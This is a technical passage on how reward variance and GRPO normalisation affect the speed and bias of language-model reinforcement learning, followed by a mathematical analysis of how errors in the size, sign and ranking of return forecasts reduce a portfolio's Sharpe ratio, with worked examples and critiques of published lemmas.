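So far we have assumed that training reaches the best policy. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, so its speed matters too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the speed of training depends on reward variance, the variance of the rewards that a reward model gives to one policy's answers to the same prompt.

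This follows from the update rule in the previous section, under which an answer's logit changes at the rate π(y) × (r(y) − average reward). If all the answers the policy is likely to give have nearly the same reward, every logit changes slowly. A very high reward for an answer the policy almost never gives doesn't help, because π(y) is close to zero.

The main theorem covers language models that write one token at a time and are trained in very small steps with exact gradients. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance under the starting policy. All else equal, cutting V by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound also applies to the true reward, and it holds however accurately the reward model ranks answers. A second theorem, for a simplified policy with a separate logit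 for each answer, shows that training with a reward model that ranks perfectly can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one good answer a much higher reward than the rest.

A common factor can cause this slowness. If a developer divides all rewards and β by 1,000, V falls by a factor of a million, and the policy follows exactly the same path at a thousandth of the speed. A higher learning rate makes up for this. But rewards can also have too little spread in a way that no common factor can fix, for instance if the likely answers have similar rewards and a few unlikely ones have very different rewards.

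In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves the order of the answers to each prompt. Before training Pythia, they normalised each reward model's scores to have the same standard deviation across a sample of prompts and answers.

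| Reward model | Reward variance | Pairs of the policy's own answers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained proxies | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |

The less accurate proxies raised the true reward considerably faster than the shrunken version. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy beat training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. Training on the accurate models made slower progress but reached a given true reward with less KL divergence.

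Across the reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The 0.83 was the highest from several set-ups, and three variations with a smaller Pythia model gave 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39. Reward variance correlated more strongly with the rise in the proxy reward, at 0.98 in the main experiment, but part of that correlation is automatic because the same shift in the policy produces a larger rise in a score that varies more.

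Razin and colleagues report that multiplying all rewards by a constant did not change the trends in preliminary experiments. Their explanation is that training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, and multiplying the rewards amplifies the noise in this estimate as much as the signal.

But their normalisation doesn't completely remove common scale, because it sets the total variance to 1, including differences between prompts, which training ignores. A reward variance of 0.26 means that only about a quarter of the true reward's variance is within prompts. The gaps between answers to the same prompt were therefore typically about 1.6 times larger for the proxy with the most variance than for the true reward. To check, Razin and colleagues repeated one of the smaller experiments with scores normalised by their average spread within prompts. The overall pattern persisted, although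 the correlation between reward variance and the rise in true reward was only 0.28.

The shrunken reward model's scores are wrong by a factor that differs between prompts. On half of the prompts, the penalty is effectively 1,000 times stronger relative to the reward than on the rest. Training for longer would barely help on those prompts, because even the best policy under such a penalty stays close to the reference policy.

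A wide spread of scores also can't make up for bad ranking. In another experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and the lowest accuracy on the policy's own answers. Training Pythia-2.8B with RM-Gemma-2B increased the reward model's score by 0.58 but the true reward by only 0.09. Training it with the more accurate GRM-Llama-3.2-3B increased that reward model's score by half as much, but the true reward by 0.17.

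### Dividing by the spread

The training method GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes both a(x) and b(x). If a reward model multiplies all scores for a prompt by 1,000, the standard deviation also grows by a factor of 1,000, so the normalised scores don't change. In the two-prompt example, GRPO would treat both prompts alike and the misallocation would disappear. Normalising over a whole batch of prompts, which Liu and colleagues describe as the usual practice in reinforcement learning, removes only a factor that all the prompts share.

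Normalising does not fully remove the shared factor when the spread is tiny. *OR Else* (2026) gives a version of the formula that adds a small constant to the standard deviation, to prevent division by a number near zero. If the constant is as large as the standard deviation, the normalised rewards are half as large as they would be without it.

The division also erases real differences between prompts. Suppose the answers to one prompt have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and those to another have 0, 0.01 and 0.02. GRPO pushes equally hard on both, although there is almost nothing to gain on the second. The KL penalty doesn't correct for this. *Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques, describes how GRPO adds the penalty to the training loss separately instead of subtracting it from the reward, so the division doesn't rescale it. If the rewards for a prompt have standard deviation s, dividing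 by s is roughly equivalent to keeping the original rewards and changing the penalty from β to βs, which makes the penalty weakest on prompts where the rewards differ least.

When an automatic checker marks answers 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the scores mean the same thing on every prompt. Dividing by each prompt's spread scales them by a factor that differs between prompts. Very easy and very hard questions have a low spread, so they get more weight. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, and their method omits the division.

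Bay and Yearick (2026) work out the size of this effect in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate p. The derivative is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a small improvement on a problem the model solves 5% of the time counts 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on one it solves half the time. On the 215,608 problems in Big-Math, dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of the training signal from extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. Whether this is harmful depends on the developer's aims. In a small simulated training run, GRPO made progress on the hardest problems while the version without division stalled.

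Rewards with intermediate values can cause more trouble. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) covers language models that recommend items. One of the rewards it analyses is the share of responders who named the recommended item. If the only successful list in a group matches an item that one responder out of 40 named, the division gives it the same advantage as a match with an item that all 40 named. In one run the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. This was a worst case. Another model trained normally with an added control on length, and the division even improved its results. The researchers still chose a reward of 0 or 1 for their own method, because the division can distort it only to a limited degree.

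If all answers in a group have the same reward, there are no reward differences to divide, and the model learns nothing from that group. Bay and Yearick calculate that with groups of eight, the answers would be all correct or all incorrect in 44% of groups on Big-Math.

In a group of two answers with different scores, the division turns the scores into +1 and −1 whatever the gap between them, so only their order is left. In larger groups, it keeps the relative sizes of the gaps, along with any errors in them.

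## When the error in size differs from item to item

If every forecast return is wrong by the same factor, the investor's portfolio stays on the efficient frontier, but forecast errors are rarely that uniform. An analyst might put one share's expected return at three times its true value and another's at half. Such errors change the mix of risky assets as well as the amount invested in them, and the portfolio drops below the frontier.

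### The Sharpe ratio depends on an angle

Write μ for the true expected excess returns and μ̃ for the forecasts. An investor who can hold cash buys some multiple of Σ⁻¹μ̃. The multiple doesn't affect the Sharpe ratio, so take it to be 1. The portfolio's true expected return is then μ′Σ⁻¹μ̃, and its variance is (Σ⁻¹μ̃)′Σ(Σ⁻¹μ̃) = μ̃′Σ⁻¹μ̃. Its Sharpe ratio is therefore

μ′Σ⁻¹μ̃ / √(μ̃′Σ⁻¹μ̃).

Correct forecasts would give the maximum, √(μ′Σ⁻¹μ). Dividing by that maximum and multiplying by it again gives

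Sharpe ratio = √(μ′Σ⁻¹μ) × ρ, where ρ = μ′Σ⁻¹μ̃ / √(μ′Σ⁻¹μ × μ̃′Σ⁻¹μ̃).

The alignment ρ of the forecasts with the true returns is the cosine of the angle between them, with length and angle measured using Σ⁻¹. An investor whose forecasts have an alignment of 0.7 gets 70% of the best attainable Sharpe ratio.

Pav (2014), in *Bounds on Portfolio Quality*, derives this law by rescaling portfolios according to their risk. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, proves it for any portfolio. Rodriguez Dominguez states it for forecasts that rank the assets correctly, but the algebra holds without that condition.

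The law is easiest to use when assets are uncorrelated. Divide each asset's true expected return by its standard deviation, which gives the asset's own Sharpe ratio, and call this its standardised return. Do the same to the forecasts. The alignment is then the ordinary cosine between the two standardised lists. (The law also covers correlated assets, but there right signs no longer guarantee a positive alignment.)

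Funds A and B from the earlier examples have standardised returns of 0.30 and 0.20. Suppose the investor forecasts 12% for A instead of 6% and gets B right. The standardised forecasts are 0.60 and 0.20, and

ρ = (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.20) / √(0.13 × 0.40) = 0.22/0.228 = 0.965.

The Sharpe ratio falls from 0.361 to 0.348. If the investor instead swaps the two forecasts, so that A's is 2% and B's is 6%, the alignment is 0.68 and the Sharpe ratio is 0.247.

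Doubling one forecast out of two lowers the Sharpe ratio by only 3.5% because a cosine is flat near its maximum. An angle of 10 degrees lowers the ratio by 1.5%, 20 degrees by 6% and 60 degrees by half. Noguer i Alonso proves more generally that an error of size ε causes a loss proportional to ε². The weights change in proportion to ε, so Noguer i Alonso uses the same flatness to explain a common complaint about optimisers, that small revisions to forecasts cause large trades. In the example, doubling the forecast halves the ratio of B to A, from 1.33 to 0.67, but has little effect on the Sharpe ratio.

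Investors with a fixed risk aversion also care about the overall size of the position. Let k be the length of the forecast list relative to the true one, √(μ̃′Σ⁻¹μ̃ / μ′Σ⁻¹μ). By the same steps as in the previous section, the investor gets a share

2kρ − k²

of the best attainable utility. With ρ = 1 this is the earlier rule for a common factor. With ρ below 1, the best length is k = ρ, so an investor with misaligned forecasts should shrink them, and even then gets only ρ² of the best utility. Forecasts longer than 2ρ leave the investor worse off than in cash. The swapped forecasts have the right signs and the right average, 4%, but their length is 1.69, which is more than twice 0.68. The investor's utility is −54% of the best attainable.

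### Random errors in size

Now take a large number of uncorrelated assets, and suppose that each forecast is the true expected return multiplied by a random positive factor. All the signs are right. If the factors are independent of the true returns, the true returns cancel from the formula for ρ, which leaves the mean of the factors divided by the square root of their mean square:

ρ = 1/√(1 + c²),

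where c is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the factors divided by their mean. The mean itself doesn't matter to the Sharpe ratio, since it acts as a common factor.

These errors often combine by multiplication, so a lognormal distribution is a natural choice for the factors. If the logarithms of the factors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, then 1 + c² = exp(s²), and the alignment is exp(−s²/2). About two thirds of the factors lie between exp(−s) and exp(s) times the median.

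| Log-deviation s | Typical error, up or down | Share of best Sharpe ratio | Share of best utility, ideal overall size | Share of best utility, factors averaging 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 88% | 78% | 72% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 61% | 37% | −72% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 14% | 2% | −5,260% |

Errors of 20% hardly matter, and typical errors of 60% still leave most of the Sharpe ratio. At s = 1, the outcome depends on the overall size of the portfolio. An investor who scales it sensibly keeps 37% of the possible utility, but one who takes the forecasts at face value does much worse than by holding cash, even though every sign is right and the factors average 1. The last column is 1 − c², which is negative when the factors' standard deviation exceeds their mean.

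Real portfolios would not reach the limit given by the figures for s = 2, because the rare, enormous factors that lower the alignment most seldom appear among a few hundred assets. With 100 equally attractive assets, the alignment would typically be about a third. That is still poor, because a handful of assets with the most inflated forecasts would account for most of the portfolio's risk.

If the assets are uncorrelated and every forecast has the right sign, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio can't fall below the smallest standardised return on the list, because at worst the mis-scaled forecasts put all the risk into the least attractive asset. For funds A and B this limit is 0.20, or 55% of the best possible Sharpe ratio. With 100 equally attractive assets it is only a tenth of the best, and with one nearly worthless asset on the list it is close to zero.

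### What signs and ranks are worth

Some investors have no sizes at all. Suppose an investor knows the sign of each expected return and nothing more, and therefore gives every asset a standardised forecast of either +1 or −1. With uncorrelated assets this puts equal risk into each position. The alignment is the average absolute standardised return divided by the root of the average squared one. If the true standardised returns are normally distributed around zero across assets, it equals √(2/π), or 80%. Signs alone thus preserve four fifths of the best Sharpe ratio. (The square of this figure, 0.64, is the κ for normally distributed returns in Zhang's formula for R².)

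The choice of the common size matters. An investor could forecast the same return, say 3%, for every asset with a positive sign, and −3% for the rest. This weights each asset by its sign divided by its variance, as Wuebben does when scoring groups of assets in one portfolio method. If half the assets have a volatility of 10% and half 40%, with the same spread of standardised returns in both halves, the alignment drops from 80% to 68%, because equal-sized forecasts imply that the less volatile assets have four times as large a return per unit of volatility.

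An investor who knows the complete ranking of the standardised returns can simply use evenly spaced forecasts centred on zero. With many assets, these forecasts are proportional to Φ(z) − 1/2, where z is the true standardised return in units of its spread and Φ is the normal distribution function. The product of z and Φ(z) − 1/2 averages 1/(2√π). Dividing this by the standard deviation of Φ(z) − 1/2, which is 1/√12, gives an alignment of √(3/π), or 98%. Spacing the forecasts like draws from a normal distribution would recover the remaining 2%.

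A ranking works this well only if zero is in the middle of it. If the average standardised return is one standard deviation above zero, 84% of assets beat cash. An investor who uses centred ranks then shorts many assets with positive expected returns, and the alignment falls to 69%, compared with 82% for signs alone.

Both results also depend on the shape of the distribution. In the next table, the distribution stays symmetric around zero while extreme values become progressively more common.

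| Distribution of true standardised returns | Signs alone | Evenly spaced ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 87% | 100% |
| Normal | 80% | 98% |
| Double exponential | 71% | 92% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 64% | 83% |
| Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 |

In the last row the distribution has infinite variance, and the alignment keeps falling towards zero as the number of assets grows. To see why, suppose that one of 100 uncorrelated assets has a standardised return of 1 and the other 99 have standardised returns close to 0.01 or −0.01, with half of the 100 positive. Almost all the available Sharpe ratio comes from the first asset. A portfolio built from perfect signs gives that asset one hundredth of the risk budget and achieves 20% of the best Sharpe ratio. One built from perfect ranks achieves 26%. So having the right signs or the right order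 does not guarantee any minimum share of the best Sharpe ratio in general.

If each sign is right with probability p, regardless of the size of the return, the wrong signs cancel some of the right ones, and the alignment is 2p − 1 times what it would be if every sign were right. In the normal case, p = 75% gives 40% of the best Sharpe ratio and p = 55% gives 8%. Even 8% may be useful. With 500 uncorrelated assets whose standardised returns are typically 0.3, the best attainable Sharpe ratio is 6.7, and 8% of that is 0.53. Real assets are correlated, and most have much smaller standardised returns.

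This p differs from the hit rate, which also depends on luck. For example, if every asset has a standardised return of either 0.30 or −0.30, knowing every sign gives a hit rate of only 62%, as with fund A earlier. A forecaster with a hit rate of 55% would have the right sign for 71% of the assets. Because the assets are equally attractive apart from sign, the alignment would be 42%.

Estimating returns from past data provides a useful comparison. Pav shows that if p now stands for the number of assets, n for the years of normally distributed returns and ζ for the best attainable annual Sharpe ratio, the expected alignment is at most

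√(nζ² / (p − 1 + nζ²)).

The bound applies to methods that learn only from the return history and have no built-in preference for particular portfolios. With ten assets, five years of data and a best Sharpe ratio of 1, their expected alignment is at most 60%. Reaching 80% would take at least 16 years of data, and 98% would take more than 200. Reliable information about signs or order, if an investor can get it, is therefore as useful as many years of return history.

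### Building a portfolio from a ranking

Almgren and Chriss (2004), in *Optimal Portfolios from Ordering Information*, worked out how an investor should choose a portfolio using a ranking and a covariance matrix but no return forecasts. They begin with all the lists of expected returns that agree with the ranking. For three shares ranked 1, 2, 3, these are the lists with r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ r₃, such as (5%, 3%, 2%) or (1%, 0%, −8%). Multiplying a list by a positive number keeps it in the set, so the set is a cone. The method also works with other beliefs, such as separate rankings within each industry, or a ranking together with a view on which shares will rise or fall.

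They then call one portfolio preferable to another if its expected return is at least as high for every list in the cone and higher for at least one. (For a plain ranking, the comparison leaves out the average return of all shares, because the ranking gives no information about it.) They call a portfolio "efficient" if no other portfolio within the risk limit is preferable to it. The efficient portfolios are those of the form V⁻¹b, where V is the covariance matrix and b is a list in the cone whose entries sum to zero. So each one is the portfolio Markowitz would choose if b were the true returns. For n shares, the efficient portfolios make up 1/n! of all possibilities, which is one in six for three shares and one in 3.6 million for ten.

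This property is much weaker than Markowitz's efficiency. A portfolio can be undominated across the whole cone and still do badly for the true expected returns. Take three uncorrelated shares with equal variances and true expected excess returns of 2%, −0.99% and −1.01%. The forecasts 1.01%, 0.99% and −2% rank them correctly, so their portfolio is efficient in Almgren and Chriss's sense, but its alignment is only 51%. With n such shares, the alignment can be as low as 1/(n − 1), which is about 1% for a hundred shares.

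Rodriguez Dominguez claims that the right ranking puts a portfolio in the efficient set and that calibration determines its position along the frontier. The first claim is true of Almgren and Chriss's efficient set. The second is true only if all the forecasts have the same error in size, as in the previous section. Other errors in size move the portfolio below Markowitz's frontier even when the ranking is perfect.

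To select one portfolio from the efficient set, Almgren and Chriss assume that all directions within the cone are equally likely, and prefer whichever of two portfolios has the higher expected return for more than half of the lists in it. They conclude that the investor should optimise on the cone's centre of mass, the centroid, as if it were the forecast. In their 2004 draft, they derive this from the premise that every plane through the origin that halves the cone passes through the centroid. The premise holds for three shares but fails for four or more, just as the lines that halve a triangle's area don't all meet at one point. A simpler justification is that the centroid is the average of the lists that agree with the ranking, so optimising on it gives the highest expected return averaged over those lists.

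To compute the centroid for n shares, one draws n independent normal numbers, sorts them from highest to lowest, repeats this many times and averages the values at each rank. The averages are close to the normal distribution's values at evenly spaced percentiles. With 50 shares, the gap between the top two forecasts is about eight times the gap between neighbours in the middle, whereas a linear set of forecasts has equal gaps throughout.

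Almgren and Chriss tested the method on US shares from 1990 to 2002, using the tendency of recent losers to outperform recent winners over the next few days. In the version with 500 shares, chosen at random from 1,000 of the largest, they ranked the shares each day by their return over the previous five days, worst first. They formed four portfolios and held each for a day. Two used the linear or centroid values directly as weights, and two used them as forecasts in an optimisation with an estimated covariance matrix. The table shows the information ratio, here the annualised average return divided by its standard deviation.

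| | Linear | Centroid | Linear, optimised | Centroid, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading at the closing prices used for the ranking | 2.97 | 3.22 | 5.82 | 6.88 |
| Ranking one day old | 2.72 | 2.84 | 3.55 | 4.20 |

Most of the improvement came from using the covariance matrix. Replacing linear forecasts with the centroid added another 18% in both rows, far more than the 2% expected for uncorrelated assets with normally distributed standardised returns. Differences in volatility may explain some of the difference. In Almgren and Chriss's simulations with a perfect ranking, the centroid beat linear forecasts by 2% when all shares were equally volatile and by 8% when the most volatile share was 20 times as volatile as the least.

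No investor could have achieved these ratios in practice. The test ignores trading costs, although the method replaces the portfolio every day, and Almgren and Chriss mention anecdotal evidence that strategies with ratios as high as 5 before costs can still lose money. They also call the first row technically impossible, because an investor can't rank shares by closing prices and trade at those same prices. They consider the one-day delay unrealistically long. With the delay and only 50 shares, optimisation lowered the ratio from 2.91 to 2.58 for linear forecasts and from 2.97 to 2.89 for the centroid.

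Their simulations also tested imperfect rankings of 500 shares. They scrambled the true order by varying amounts and measured the scrambling with a distance that converts directly into the rank correlation between the investor's ranking and the true one.

| Rank correlation with the true order | Information ratio, equal volatilities | Share kept | Information ratio, 20-fold range of volatilities | Share kept |
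|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4 | 100% | 40.4 | 100% |
| 0.98 | 21.1 | 99% | 39.2 | 97% |
| 0.92 | 19.9 | 93% | 34.5 | 85% |
| 0.50 | 11.2 | 52% | 15.7 | 39% |
| about 0 | 0.0 | 0% | −0.8 | −2% |

The ratios are unrealistically high because the simulated investor has information that no real investor has, but the share of the ratio that remains when the ranking has errors is still informative. With equal volatilities, the information ratio falls almost exactly in proportion to the rank correlation, which is consistent with the alignment law. Almgren and Chriss describe the method as highly robust to errors in the ranking. That is fair for small errors, but an investor whose ranking has a correlation of 0.1 with the true one should expect about a tenth of the possible Sharpe ratio.

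A ranking can supplement numerical forecasts instead of replacing them. *A Statistical Model with Qualitative Input* (2017) uses rankings to refine estimates of expected returns before the optimisation, and finds that this can make the estimates more accurate when there are many assets.

### Distortions that preserve signs and order

Rodriguez Dominguez tested the cost of wrong sizes in a simulation that leaves every sign and rank intact. The simulated market has 120 assets with normally distributed expected returns and a covariance matrix built from three common factors. Each forecast is the true expected return with its size raised to a power:

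μ̃ᵢ = sign(μᵢ) × |μᵢ|ᵖ, with exponents p from 0.6 to 1.4.

At p = 1 the forecasts are correct. A lower exponent compresses the differences between assets, and a higher one exaggerates them. If one asset has 10 times the expected return of another, its forecast is 4 times as large at p = 0.6 and 25 times as large at p = 1.4. The Sharpe ratio peaked at p = 1 and declined smoothly on both sides. The pattern was the same with 1,000 assets and exponents from 0.5 to 2.

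The alignment law shows how small a decline to expect. For uncorrelated assets with equal volatilities and normally distributed returns, the alignment is

ρ = E|z|¹⁺ᵖ / √(E|z|²ᵖ),

where z is a standard normal variable and E denotes the average.

| Exponent p | 0 (signs only) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of best Sharpe ratio | 80% | 96% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 92% | 77% |

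The loss is at most about 2% across the whole range of the main experiment. It is this small because the largest proportional errors fall on assets with expected returns near zero, which contribute little to the portfolio whatever their forecasts. Independent random errors with the same spread of log factors as at p = 0.6 would cause a 9% loss.

Rodriguez Dominguez uses the experiment as evidence that wrong sizes are more to blame than wrong signs. But the experiment contains no sign errors, so it can't compare the two, whereas the alignment law can. If an investor gets every size right but gets the sign wrong for a random 1% of uncorrelated assets, the Sharpe ratio falls by 2%, about as much as under the most severe distortion in the main experiment.

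## Correlated assets: how forecasts with the right signs can lose money

With uncorrelated assets, a portfolio built on forecasts with the right signs always makes money on average, but correlation removes this guarantee. In both examples below, two shares have a correlation of 0.9 and the investor gets both signs right, yet the portfolio has a negative expected return.

### Right signs, wrong order

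Shares A and B each have a variance of 1, and their true expected excess returns are 1 and 0.2. The investor forecasts 0.2 for A and 1 for B. (Only the proportions matter here. Expected returns of 5% and 1% with volatilities of 20% would give the same alignment.)

The covariance matrix Σ has ones on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Its inverse has ones on the diagonal and −0.9 elsewhere, all divided by 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The portfolio is therefore proportional to

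Σ⁻¹μ̃ = (0.2 − 0.9 × 1, 1 − 0.9 × 0.2) / 0.19 = (−0.70, 0.82) / 0.19.

For every 0.82 invested in B, the investor shorts 0.70 of A. The forecast return on this trade is −0.70 × 0.2 + 0.82 × 1 = 0.68, but the true expected return is −0.70 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.2 = −0.536. The true returns and the forecasts both have a squared length of 0.68/0.19, so the alignment is −0.536/0.68 = −0.79. The Sharpe ratio is −1.49, while the best attainable ratio is 1.89. With correct forecasts, the investor would have bought 0.82 of A and shorted 0.70 of B.

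The investor shorts A, despite expecting it to rise, because shorting A hedges B well. When B moves by 1, A moves by 0.9 on average, so buying one unit of A and shorting 0.9 of B leaves a variance of only 0.19. The forecast return on this hedged position is 0.2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.70, so the investor takes the opposite side. But the original position's true expected return is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = +0.82. With two assets, the optimal weight on each is its hedged return divided by γ times the variance left after hedging. The sign of a hedged return depends on the sizes of both forecasts, so an error in size can reverse a position.

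The investor starts to short A once the correlation c exceeds 0.2. The portfolio loses money on average once c exceeds 0.385, because μ′Σ⁻¹μ̃ has the same sign as 0.4 − 1.04c. The alignment is −0.14 at c = 0.5 and −0.98 at c = 0.99.

We can also describe the error using two uncorrelated portfolios, one that holds A and B and one that holds A and shorts B. The forecast expected return is correct for the first, at 1.2, but is −0.8 instead of +0.8 for the second. The second portfolio has a variance of 0.2 and the first 3.8, so the optimiser takes a far larger position in the second. Right signs for the individual assets don't guarantee positive alignment, but right signs for a full set of uncorrelated portfolios like these do.

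### Right signs and right order

In the first example, the investor ranked the shares wrongly. Now suppose that A has a volatility of 2 and B a volatility of 1, again with a correlation of 0.9. The true expected excess returns are 1 for A and 0.8 for B, and the forecasts are 1 and 0.1. The forecasts have the right signs and rank the shares correctly, and the forecast for A is exactly right.

The covariance between the shares is 0.9 × 2 × 1 = 1.8, and the determinant of Σ is 4 × 1 − 1.8² = 0.76. The portfolio is proportional to

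Σ⁻¹μ̃ = (1 × 1 − 1.8 × 0.1, 4 × 0.1 − 1.8 × 1) / 0.76 = (0.82, −1.40) / 0.76.

Its forecast return, leaving out the common factor, is 0.82 − 0.14 = 0.68, but its true expected return is 0.82 − 1.12 = −0.30. The two lists again have equal lengths, so the alignment is −0.30/0.68 = −0.44.

A moves by 1.8 for each unit that B moves, so hedging one unit of A means shorting 1.8 of B. The investor expects the hedge to cost 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, but it actually costs 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44, more than A earns. The correct portfolio shorts A and buys B, even though A has the higher expected return.

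Experiments with real returns also show that better forecasts of correlated assets need not produce better portfolios. In *Lost in Translation*, Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke (2024) made forecasts artificially accurate by blending up to 10% of the return that actually followed into a historical average. For an investor who only timed the US stock market, the Sharpe ratio rose with accuracy. In mean-variance portfolios of US industries, greater accuracy raised the average return, so the reversal in the examples did not occur, but the Sharpe ratio improved only at first and then fell or fluctuated. Salcher and colleagues attribute this to the growing spread of the forecasts, which led to extreme weights. As in the examples, the optimiser reacted strongly to differences between forecasts.

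### What a ban on short positions changes

If every asset's true expected excess return is positive, a portfolio without short positions can't have a negative expected excess return. In both examples, an investor who can hold cash but can't go short buys only the share that looks better after hedging.

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio, shorts allowed | −1.49 | −0.42 |
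| Best attainable, shorts allowed | 1.89 | 0.95 |
| Holding when shorts are banned | B only | A only |
| Sharpe ratio, shorts banned | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Best attainable, shorts banned | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The ban turns losses into gains, but it nearly halves the best attainable ratio in the first example. It also doesn't correct the size of the position, so the investor there buys five times too much of B and would be better off in cash.

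The ban on short selling gives no protection if the investor can buy a hedge. Suppose a fund that pays the opposite of A's return replaces share A in the first example. The fund's true expected return is −1, the investor forecasts −0.2, and its correlation with B is −0.9. The forecasts now have the right signs and the right order. The investor expects the fund to lose little and to offset much of B's risk, so they buy 0.70 of it for every 0.82 of B. Their true expected return is −0.536, the same as before, without any short positions.

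Rodriguez Dominguez found that banning short positions helped considerably in a test on 1,350 bonds, with the portfolio re-estimated from rolling windows of 252 trading days. The ban raised the average Sharpe ratio from −0.65 to 0.30 with ordinary sample covariances, and from 1.18 to 1.48 with covariances shrunk to reduce noise. We can't attribute the improvement to errors in the return forecasts alone, because 252 days are far too few to estimate the covariances of 1,350 bonds, and a ban also limits the damage from errors in the covariances.

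### Repairing the lemma on fully invested portfolios

According to the lemma of Rodriguez Dominguez discussed earlier, if the sum of each asset's forecast times its true return, μ̃′μ, is positive, then the frontier is smooth and convex, with positive true returns. But the proof relies on the sign of μ′Σ⁻¹μ̃, which can differ from the sign of μ̃′μ when assets are correlated. In the first example, μ̃′μ is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, while μ′Σ⁻¹μ̃ is −0.536/0.19 = −2.82.

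The lemma assumes full investment, and it also fails for this example under that assumption. Without cash, the investor puts 0.5 − 4/γ in A and the rest in B.

| γ | A / B | Forecast return | True expected return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% / 90% | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| 5 | −30% / 130% | 1.24 | −0.04 | 1.04 |
| 2 | −150% / 250% | 2.20 | −1.00 | 1.32 |
| 1 | −350% / 450% | 3.80 | −2.60 | 2.04 |

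As the investor takes more risk, the forecast return rises but the true expected return falls. This is over-optimisation, and it happens even though every forecast has the right sign. The true expected returns trace a smooth, downward-sloping curve, and each portfolio on it has the lowest expected return available for its risk.

A graph of the forecast returns would not show any of this. In the code that Rodriguez Dominguez published for five S&P 500 shares, the frontier plots returns calculated from the same averages that the optimiser used. Such a curve is smooth and convex whatever the forecasts are, so it can't show that they are useful.

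To repair the lemma, write out the true expected return of a fully invested portfolio. It equals the return of the minimum-variance portfolio plus C/γ, where

C = μ′Σ⁻¹μ̃ − (1′Σ⁻¹μ)(1′Σ⁻¹μ̃) / (1′Σ⁻¹1).

The subtracted term comes from the requirement that the weights sum to one. If C is positive, the frontier slopes upwards, so a less risk-averse investor earns a higher expected return. If the minimum-variance portfolio's expected return is also positive, the expected return is positive at every level of risk aversion. In the example, C is −2.82 − 0.38 = −3.20. For an investor who can hold cash, the subtracted term disappears and the condition is that μ′Σ⁻¹μ̃, and therefore the alignment, is positive.

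Putting Σ⁻¹ into the lemma's assumption is not enough to rule out a loss. For the two uncorrelated funds with swapped forecasts, μ′Σ⁻¹μ̃ is 0.15, but C is 0.15 − 0.18 = −0.03, which is why that portfolio could lose money.

With only two assets and no cash, C is positive whenever the investor ranks them correctly, so the second example loses money only if the investor can also hold cash. Cash is a third asset with an excess return of zero, and it comes last in both the forecasts and the true returns. An investor who ranks three assets correctly can therefore still lose money.

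The problem did not show up in the same paper's simulations, because Rodriguez Dominguez drew the true returns independently of Σ and chose the forecast errors at random. With hundreds of assets, such errors rarely concentrate in the low-variance combinations where the optimiser takes its largest positions, so the ordinary cosine between forecasts and true returns stays close to the alignment.

Most shares in a stock market rise and fall together and have positive expected returns. Suppose 100 shares each have a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.5 with one another. Their true expected excess returns are all positive, with an average of 6% and a standard deviation of 2% across shares. The forecasts are also all positive, with the same average and spread, but they are uncorrelated with the true returns across shares. The ordinary cosine is 0.90, but the alignment is only 0.08. The optimised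 portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.12, compared with 0.42 for a portfolio with equal amounts of all 100 shares. If that correlation between forecasts and true returns were −0.1 instead of zero, the optimised portfolio would lose money on average.

### Do investors need causal models?

Rodriguez Dominguez offered the lemma in a reply to Marcos López de Prado and co-authors, who argue that investors need models of what causes returns. The dispute is about factor investing, in which people buy shares that share a measurable characteristic they believe earns a premium, such as a low price relative to the company's book value. They usually estimate the premium by regression. *The Case for Causal Factor Investing* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2024) argues that these estimates are unbiased only if the regression matches the causal structure behind the data.

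*Causality and Factor Investing* (López de Prado and Zoonekynd, 2025) describes two ways to get a model's causal structure wrong, either of which can reverse the sign of a coefficient. A researcher may leave out a confounder, a variable that influences both the factor and the return, or include a collider, a variable that both of them influence. Including a collider is especially deceptive because it improves the fit. Investors can't profit from that improvement because they observe the collider only after the return is set.

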